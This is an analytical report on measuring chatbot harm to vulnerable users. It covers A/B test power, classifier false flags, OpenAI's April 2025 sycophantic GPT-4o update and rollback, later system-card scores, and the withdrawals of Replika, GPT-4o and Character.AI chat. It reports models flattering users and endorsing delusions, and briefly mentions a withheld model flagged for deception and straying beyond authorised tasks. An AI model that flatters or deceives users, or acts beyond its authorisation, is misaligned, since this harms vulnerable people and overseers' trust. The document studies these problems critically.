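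Suppose a new version raises the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.084%. This is a relative increase of one fifth, or 140,000 more people among a billion users. The number of people needed in each group to detect it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a test of two identical versions would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real increase of this size four times in five.

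| Increase to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| 0.07% to 0.084% | 616,000 |
| 0.0007% to 0.00084% | 62 million |

With 616,000 people in each group, the developer would expect about 431 cases with the old version and 517 with the new one. With 10,000 in each group, as in Chai's engagement tests, it would expect about seven and eight. A test of that size can easily show that people send more messages, but it provides almost no evidence about psychosis.

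The last row of the table covers an event a hundred times rarer, such as a crisis that ends in hospital. A test to detect a difference in how often this happens would need 124 million people, about an eighth of ChatGPT's weekly users, and the company would still have to find out who went to hospital. For the rarest and most serious outcomes, an A/B test that finds no difference is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

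### Why most flags can be wrong

The calculation above assumes that the developer can identify every case correctly. In practice, a classifier has to find the relevant messages among billions of others. Its sensitivity is the share of relevant messages it flags, and its specificity is the share of irrelevant messages it does not flag.

If 0.01% of messages are relevant, a million messages contain 100 relevant ones. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90 of these, plus 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 messages. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, about 0.9%, would be correct.

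False flags can also distort an estimate of how common a problem is. A developer that knows the classifier's accuracy exactly can correct for them. But if the true specificity is 98.99% and the developer assumes 99%, the corrected estimate is about 0.021%, twice the real rate. This is why OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures.

False flags also make A/B tests less sensitive. If the same classifier sorted users instead of messages, detecting the rise from 0.07% to 0.084% would take about 10.7 million people in each group, 17 times as many as with perfect identification. This estimate assumes the classifier makes errors equally often in both groups, but a new version that encourages people to write more fiction could produce more false flags without harming anyone.

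A second check can remove many of the false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI designed for mental health support. A fast classifier flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If a second check were as accurate as the classifier in the example and made independent mistakes, about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the system would miss 19 of the 100 relevant messages instead of 10.

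In Stamatis and colleagues' own audit of Ash, false alarms were less common when the threshold for flagging a conversation was higher. A separate language model judged each conversation four times, and psychologists read those it flagged that Ash's classifier had missed. When the researchers required only one flag out of four, 231 of the 276 conversations the psychologists read (84%) contained no risk. When they required three, 33 of 68 (49%) contained no risk. The two batches came from different months, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

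Human review is also hard to scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. At the error rates in the example, such a team would have to read about 10,000 of every million messages.

### What no failures can prove

A developer might run 1,000 tests of a dangerous situation and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. When no failures occur, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

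If 1.5 million people a week each had one conversation about suicidal plans, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 4,500 failures a week. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 20 scripts 50 times each reveals little about situations the scripts don't cover.

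A large audit of live conversations may include few that test a safeguard. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found none in which someone at risk of suicide failed to receive crisis resources, and three in which someone who mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent received none. But most of the conversations involved no risk. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of the conversations the judge flagged, and psychologists confirmed risk in another 80, so the audit identified at most 536 that tested the safeguards. Even if all 536 had concerned suicide, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 0.6%.

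Nobody read the conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged, so the researchers call their failure rate a lower bound. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The audit is still a useful example for other developers because it starts from a random sample of real conversations and reports how many of them people had to read.

### The estimated fall in bad replies

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update and related safeguards had reduced the share of live replies that did not fully comply with its taxonomies. Compared with the August version of GPT-5, the estimated reduction was 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures are separate from the clinicians' ratings and the automated test scores. OpenAI calls the test scores "Production Benchmarks" in its system cards, but they do not come from live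 use.

A fall of this size may not apply to all sensitive conversations, because a developer can grade only the ones it finds, and those it misses may be harder for the model to handle. In an invented example, a classifier finds 60% of the relevant conversations, and an update cuts the failure rate in these from 10% to 3.5%, a fall of 65%. The other 40% contain only subtle hints, and the model fails in 20% of them both before and after the update. The overall failure rate therefore drops from 14% to 10.1%, a fall of only 28%.

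The phrase "do not fully comply" also covers mistakes of very different severity. A reply that omits a helpline and one that confirms a delusion may each count as one failure, so the total could fall sharply even if the most dangerous replies stayed as common as before.

To check the estimate, outsiders would need the failure rates before and after the update, the number of conversations graded, how OpenAI selected them and the taxonomies it used. They would also need to know whether both versions ran at the same time, since the mix of users can change between August and October. The most convincing check would be for independent clinicians to grade a random sample of old and new replies, including some from conversations that OpenAI's classifier had not flagged, without knowing which version produced each reply.

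The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's systems fail to send parents an alert, how long alerts take to arrive or how many families have linked accounts. Outsiders can create test accounts, but only OpenAI can count how many real alerts arrived late.

### Slow harms and satisfied users

Emotional reliance can take months to develop. Someone might enjoy a friendlier chatbot in the first week, begin talking to it every night in the second month and stop seeing friends in the fourth. A two-week A/B test would record only the enjoyment. Even in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a friendlier chatbot faded while users' sadness at parting from it did not.

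People can also disappear from the data when they come to harm. If someone stops using ChatGPT because they are in hospital, their account looks the same as one whose owner lost interest. If the developer measures satisfaction only among remaining users, the version may look better because the people it harmed have left.

Overall satisfaction can rise even when harmed users stay and complain. Suppose an update increases the share of satisfied users from 80% to 82% but doubles the share who suffer serious harm from 0.05% to 0.1%. Even if every newly harmed user went from satisfied to dissatisfied, that would lower the satisfied share by only 0.05 percentage points. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI released its April 2025 update because "performance metrics won out over vibes".

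Harmed users may also be among the most satisfied, since someone who thinks a chatbot has exposed a conspiracy has good reason to rate it highly. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Most people who appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs still held those beliefs and did not express regret.

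Sharma and colleagues also found that these conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They could not identify the cause, but the models or the people who chose to send feedback may have changed.

### Ways to find harm sooner

A long-term holdout is a small, randomly chosen group of users who keep an older version, or go without a new feature, for months after everyone else gets the update. The developer can compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and feelings of dependence after the novelty has worn off. Web companies have long used holdouts to measure slow effects of advertising. Chatbot developers may run them without announcing it, so it is hard to tell whether any of them uses one to watch for emotional reliance.

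Usage data alone would not answer these questions, so a holdout would need follow-up surveys, like the questionnaires in OpenAI's trial with MIT. The surveys should also reach people who have left the product, or they will miss those who quit because they felt worse and those who no longer needed support.

A developer can detect harm with fewer people by studying those most likely to be affected. Suppose 10% of a high-risk group would show signs of a crisis with the old version and 12% with the new one. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 people on each version, compared with the 616,000 needed to detect the same relative increase among ordinary users. The results would not apply to everyone, but a problem in this group could justify delaying a release.

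Averages can hide heavy users. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without a break. That could be almost 20,000 people in every million, and the average does not show how they are doing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, adds that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. OpenAI sees this as a sign that its measures work, but without a comparison group that got no reminders, the figure does not show how many of these teenagers would have stopped anyway.

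Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. A formal system could also let relatives and doctors report such cases, like the systems drug regulators use for suspected side effects. Useful reports would record the date, the model version, the length of the conversation and whether memory was on. The number of reports would not show how common a harm is, because publicity also leads more people to report it.

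Sharma and colleagues have already used Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations in bulk. Language models label each conversation, group similar ones and write summaries that leave out identifying details, so researchers can study patterns without reading people's chats. However, outsiders who receive only anonymised patterns, as Transluce did, still depend on the developer's labels and cannot check a disputed case against the original conversation.

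Privacy also limits what Clio can reveal about reliance. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, which rarely show whether someone has gradually given up friends or work. Following the same person over time would show much more, but the developer would have to keep a record of that person's mental health.

### The ethics of live experiments

A medical researcher who wanted to test two ways of responding to suicidal patients would normally need approval from an ethics board, the patients' consent and rules for stopping early. Companies routinely run A/B tests on users who don't know they are taking part. This matters much more when one version might be worse for someone in crisis than when the test compares button colours.

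There is still a good argument for testing a new version on a small random group of users first. Releasing it to everyone at once is also an experiment on users, but with more people and no comparison group for detecting harm. If the developer has good reason to think both the old and new versions are safe and does not know which is better, a small random test exposes fewer people to a mistake. Leaving vulnerable users out of the test would protect them for a few weeks, but they would then get the new version at launch with no evidence of how it affects people like them.

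This argument does not justify withholding a safeguard that the developer believes works. After OpenAI estimated that the October version of GPT-5 produced 65% fewer bad replies about suicide, it could not reasonably have kept a holdout group on the August version for six months. It could more easily justify a holdout for a friendlier voice or a new kind of memory, since people lose little by waiting for these. Testers should also decide in advance which results will end the experiment. If the harm is very rare, they may have to stop after a few serious cases, long before the difference is statistically significant.

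Asking for consent makes a study fairer but can make its results less representative. Stamatis and colleagues used conversations only from people who had opted in, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study. People who are paranoid or ashamed may be the least likely to opt in, yet they are among those a developer most needs to understand. A developer could analyse anonymised data from everyone and ask for consent before surveying people or reading their chats.

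Many users may not expect anyone to read their chats. Cox (2026) drew on leaked documents and real prompts in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Closer monitoring of heavy users would expose more of these conversations to strangers. If users respond by hiding suicidal thoughts, the developer will record fewer signs of crisis and may mistake the drop for an improvement.

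## Deciding whether to launch

A company has to decide whether to release a new version before it can know how that version affects people in crisis. Offline tests, testers' impressions and A/B results may also conflict. OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail because it turned out badly.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

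Testing each change separately can easily miss a problem like this. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, training favours flattery once the weight on user feedback passes one third. Three changes that each added 0.12 to that weight would be harmless individually, but together they would bring it to 0.36, which is above the threshold.

Most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

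The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT's flattery was absurd. When one of them jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

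### The choice between versions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They report that engineers built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version called HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day, which had become an important measure of success for the product team.

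Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a test result. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning, and ignoring that is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague feeling.

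A suitable test was also technically possible. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March, and described its replies as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that relies on reversing bad launches needs an earlier version that it knows is safe and is willing to use.

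### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good
- offer an optional alpha phase before some launches
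- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest progress has been in testing. When OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), its safety review before each release covered psychosis, mania, isolated delusions and emotional reliance. In August 2026, the company began publishing separate results for users under 18. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that replaying past conversations through a candidate model improved OpenAI's risk estimates and made models less likely to detect that they were being tested.

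However, neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes a separate score for sycophancy, the problem that prompted the promises. OpenAI may well test for it internally, but outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether a new model flatters people more than the last one.

OpenAI's communication about updates has improved too. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It announced the August 2026 update in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* and published a system card that included worsened results.

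It is harder to check whether testers' impressions now have more influence on launch decisions, because the GPT-5.1 card includes scores and live measurements but no testers' opinions. Public examples of an alpha phase are also hard to find, but OpenAI promised one only "in some cases".

OpenAI has shown it will hold back a model because of its behaviour. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the company had withdrawn its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The reported concerns were deception and straying beyond authorised tasks, not treatment of people in distress. There seems to be no public case of a poor mental health score stopping the release of a new ChatGPT model.

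If a model does poorly on a mental health test, the developer could correct it and test it again instead of cancelling the launch. Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar response to another safety problem in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found these models easier to trick into giving harmful help than their predecessor, and changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

### Mental health scores without a published pass mark

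OpenAI's system cards regularly report results for psychosis and mania (under the heading "mental health"), emotional reliance and self-harm. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 improved on all three. The cards for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (both October 2026) include conversations with simulated users. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The Sol and Luna cards also include MentalHealthBench.

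OpenAI does not appear to have published a score on any of these tests that would block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card, says that the company tests whether the model "meets our safety bar", but does not give a number. By contrast, OpenAI has named two levels of capability for cyberattacks and biological weapons, "High" and "Critical", that require additional safeguards. Its GPT-6 Astra card also describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before most staff could use it as a coding agent.

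The August 2026 release shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI gave paying subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and made the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna the default on its free and cheapest plans. The table shows the share of replies to difficult simulated users that broke none of OpenAI's rules.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
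|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The failure rate on self-harm rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but launched Sol anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had given a similar explanation for GPT-5.3 Instant.

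There are reasonable arguments for that decision. The test used deliberately hard conversations and left out safeguards such as classifiers. On a separate self-harm test with fixed conversations, Sol scored 93.4%, almost the same as the June model's 93.7%. When a company runs many tests, some apparent declines will also be due to chance. If a new model were exactly as safe as the old one, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would have about a 40% chance of showing at least one significant decline.

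But OpenAI did not publish the size of the live experiments, and it had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that small A/B tests give very uncertain estimates of rare failures. It could have repeated the self-harm test with new conversations before launch to check whether the decline was real.

In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. Live measurements also suggested that it handled emotional reliance worse, though with low statistical confidence. Whether the release counted as a step backwards therefore depended on which older model OpenAI compared it with.

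### Four ways to decide

Writing the decision rule before seeing the results makes it harder to explain away a bad score. The hypothetical release below shows how much the choice of rule matters.

A developer replays 5,000 real exchanges in which users showed signs of suicidal planning. Clinicians judge that the current model fails in 4% of them and the candidate in 5%. Allowing for chance, the increase is probably between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The candidate gives better medical advice and users prefer it, but two experienced testers say that it agrees too readily when people call their situation hopeless.

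| Rule | Requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the current model | The increase in failures is almost certainly below 2 points | Launch |
| Absolute failure limit | The model fails in no more than 3% of exchanges | Hold |
| Expected harm against benefit | The benefits outweigh the additional harm | Depends on an unknown figure |
| Expert veto | No senior tester objects | Hold |

The first rule is practical because it compares the candidate with what people would otherwise use, but it lets small declines in safety add up. If five updates each added one percentage point, the failure rate would rise from 4% to 9% even though every update had passed. The developer can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the safest earlier version as well as the latest one. The developer also has to justify the margin, since this candidate would fail if the margin were one point.

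An absolute limit prevents that gradual decline and is easy for outsiders to understand. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, requires an appropriate resource in 95% of replies about severe harms. In the invented case, however, the current model also exceeds the limit, so holding the candidate leaves users with a model that fails the same standard. The developer would need a plan to correct or withdraw the current model. It would also have to keep the test unchanged, because a 3% failure rate means something different if the conversations become harder.

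Of these rules, only an expert veto could have stopped the April 2025 update on the evidence OpenAI had. Nobody had measured sycophancy, so there was no score to which a numerical rule could apply. But testers also object to harmless changes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidates have a serious flaw, and that testers object to 7 of those and to 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of their 25 vetoes would block a release that had no serious flaw.

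That may still be worthwhile if a mistaken veto delays the launch by a week and a mistaken launch harms people. A more limited veto would delay the launch only while staff test the specific concern. In April 2025, staff could have measured how often HH agreed with users who were plainly wrong, and compared that rate with the rates for several earlier versions. Comparing HH with GG alone might have made HH look acceptable, since GG was sycophantic too.

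### The number nobody knows

Weighing harm against benefit is the most complete approach in principle, because it considers everyone the release affects. The additional harm each week is roughly

H = N × s × d × h

where N is the number of weekly users, s is the share who have a relevant exchange, d is the increase in the failure rate, and h is the chance that a failed reply causes serious harm that a good reply would have prevented.

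Among one billion users, 0.15%, or 1.5 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If each has one conversation showing these signs, raising the failure rate by one percentage point would affect about 15,000 of them.

Nobody knows h, the share of failed replies that cause serious harm. If it is one in 10,000, the update harms one or two more people a week; if it is one in 100, the update harms 150 more. Chat logs can show that a bad reply came before a tragedy, but not whether a good reply would have prevented it. A developer can estimate the other terms by sampling conversations, provided it measures d in ordinary sensitive conversations and not in a deliberately difficult test.

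The calculation can still be useful if the developer works backwards from the benefits. Suppose the candidate's better medical advice would save 30 people a week from harm of similar severity. The benefits and harms are then equal if one failed reply in 500 causes serious harm, because 15,000 / 500 = 30. Clinicians could not say exactly how often a failed reply causes serious harm, but they might be able to say whether one in 500 seems too high or too low. If they disagree widely, the developer knows that it cannot tell whether launching would do more good than harm.

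### ChatGPT's adult-content mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT raised the same problem, since little was known about how they would affect vulnerable users. The company had faced a similar question in 2020, when Replika was using its technology. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions, and some said they needed the companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI staff thought that supplying Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

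According to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, Altman announced on 14 October 2025 that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company announced the launch month before hearing from its new expert council, which it planned to ask how erotica might affect users' well-being.

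OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reports that critics worried about content moderation and emotional attachment. One adviser warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". This worry is plausible because someone who sees a chatbot as a lover may take its words more seriously in a crisis.

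Age checks were another obstacle. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) cites unacceptable error rates in OpenAI's age verification. Mistaking a minor for an adult matters much more when the adult version includes erotic chat.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the plan. It was concentrating on business customers and coding tools as competition grew, and investors were among those who objected. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the decision to a wish to prevent harm. The other reports suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The advisers' objections may have influenced the decision, but the case does not show that they could have stopped a feature the company and its investors still wanted.

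OpenAI now wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). A trial with consenting adults could follow the design Kirk and colleagues used to study friendliness, with random assignment and at least a month of follow-up. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult-content feature still had no launch date. OpenAI's August system card describes an extra filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

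### Speed and delay

Delaying a release can also harm people if the new version is safer. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut bad replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Suppose the previous version had failed in 5% of exchanges on these subjects, and 1.5 million people a week had one such exchange each. The old version would have given about 75,000 bad replies a week and the new one about 26,000, so each extra week of testing would have meant almost 49,000 more.

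The case for launching quickly is also stronger when a mistake can be reversed quickly. A one-percentage-point rise in failures that reaches 15,000 people a week would produce about 8,600 bad replies in four days, but 390,000 if it went unnoticed for six months. OpenAI noticed HH's flattery within days because users mocked it in public. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not then searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A version that slowly deepened people's delusions could have stayed in use much longer, especially if those people liked it.

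Competition can make a company underestimate this danger. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite the slight declines in its offline scores, and described it as more conversational. The goal gave staff a reason to favour a version that people would use more, though the timing does not prove that the goal influenced the decision. Lawsuits also allege that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024.

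Delaying a launch helps only if the developer uses the time to learn something. In April 2025, a few days of testing for sycophancy could have changed the decision to launch HH, while another week of the same A/B test would probably have confirmed that people liked it. Replaying past conversations can shorten the delay further.

Developers can also avoid some of the conflict by releasing safety fixes separately. OpenAI was reluctant to return to a version older than GG because each version combined changes in personality with improvements in mathematics and coding. But it changed the system prompt in a single night. If a small change makes replies to suicidal users safer, the developer can release it quickly and test a friendlier personality or a new kind of memory for several more weeks.

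## Withdrawing a chatbot that people are attached to

Releasing a safer model doesn't protect people who keep using the old one, so a developer may have to withdraw the old model, though this can also cause harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have nobody else may be especially exposed to its flattery, and may also suffer most when it disappears. The developer has to weigh these two harms, often for the same people.

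De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured how strong these attachments can be. In one survey, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things for good. They expected to mourn Replika (64 on a 100-point scale) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). Replika stood out less on disappointment, since they expected to be just as disappointed to lose a favourite app. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, so the average user is probably less attached.

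### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere.

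Replika gave users no notice of the change. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject", and users did not know why or how long this would last. Some wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

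De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from about 23 before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. No similar shift towards negative posts occurred at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. Posts containing words linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it.

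Counting such words is a crude way to measure distress. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 24 blamed the loss of the companion. Upset users may also have posted more than contented ones. The study is good evidence that the change distressed some people, but it cannot show what share of Replika's users became unwell.

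The researchers also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. In some versions, the companion became cold and rejected the user. In some, the company also offered a way to return to the old companion.

| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced but did not eliminate mourning when the companion had changed. When nothing had changed, the same option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. People were reacting to an imagined event, and a real loss could feel better or worse than they expect.

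### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as technical progress. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

OpenAI could have expected some of this. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. Yet *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

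In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in the week after the removal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and some posts did both. One user said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and complained of getting no warning.

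Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that letting people choose might have reduced it. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are a poor sample of ChatGPT's users.

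On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative abilities that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. As a replacement, it pointed users to settings for a friendlier tone and more warmth or enthusiasm.

A share of 0.1% is 100,000 people in every 100 million. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, the share among paying subscribers, the only users who could choose GPT-4o, must have been higher. The notice gave low usage as the reason for withdrawing the model, though some users might have accepted a safety reason. It did not mention the model's record with vulnerable users, although OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o.

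Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, despite the advance notice. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2% were mainly about alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so they show what committed supporters wanted, not how most former users coped.

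*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", and suggests that the protest may have been grief over a lost attachment rather than a sober judgement that the replacements were worse. Grief and judgement are hard to tell apart in a social media post, and they call for different remedies. A warmer replacement may help someone who misses the style, but not someone who believes that a particular friend has died.

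### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. It cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and was also facing lawsuits from families. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit in the weeks before the cut-off, Fortune (2025) reported.

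In place of chat, the company promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. These let teenagers keep the characters in their lives and do something creative with them, but not talk to them about a bad day. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users objected that the restrictions were designed as if sexual content were the only issue, and that they also took away comfort and creative play. These users wanted narrower limits, time to adjust and alternatives.

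Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that several users described the ban as "absolute hell", though the researchers consider the ban much needed. These accounts do not show how most teenagers reacted, and no published study appears to have examined how the ban affected their mental health.

The ban also depended on knowing who was a minor. Character.AI combined its own age-prediction model with checks by outside companies. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still got access. The teenagers most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to give a false age, which lets them keep the companion but may remove the protections meant for minors.

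### Measured distress after a withdrawal

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compares 30 changes on 19 platforms that disrupted people's relationships with a chatbot, including all three cases above. Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the changes. In 20 cases, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

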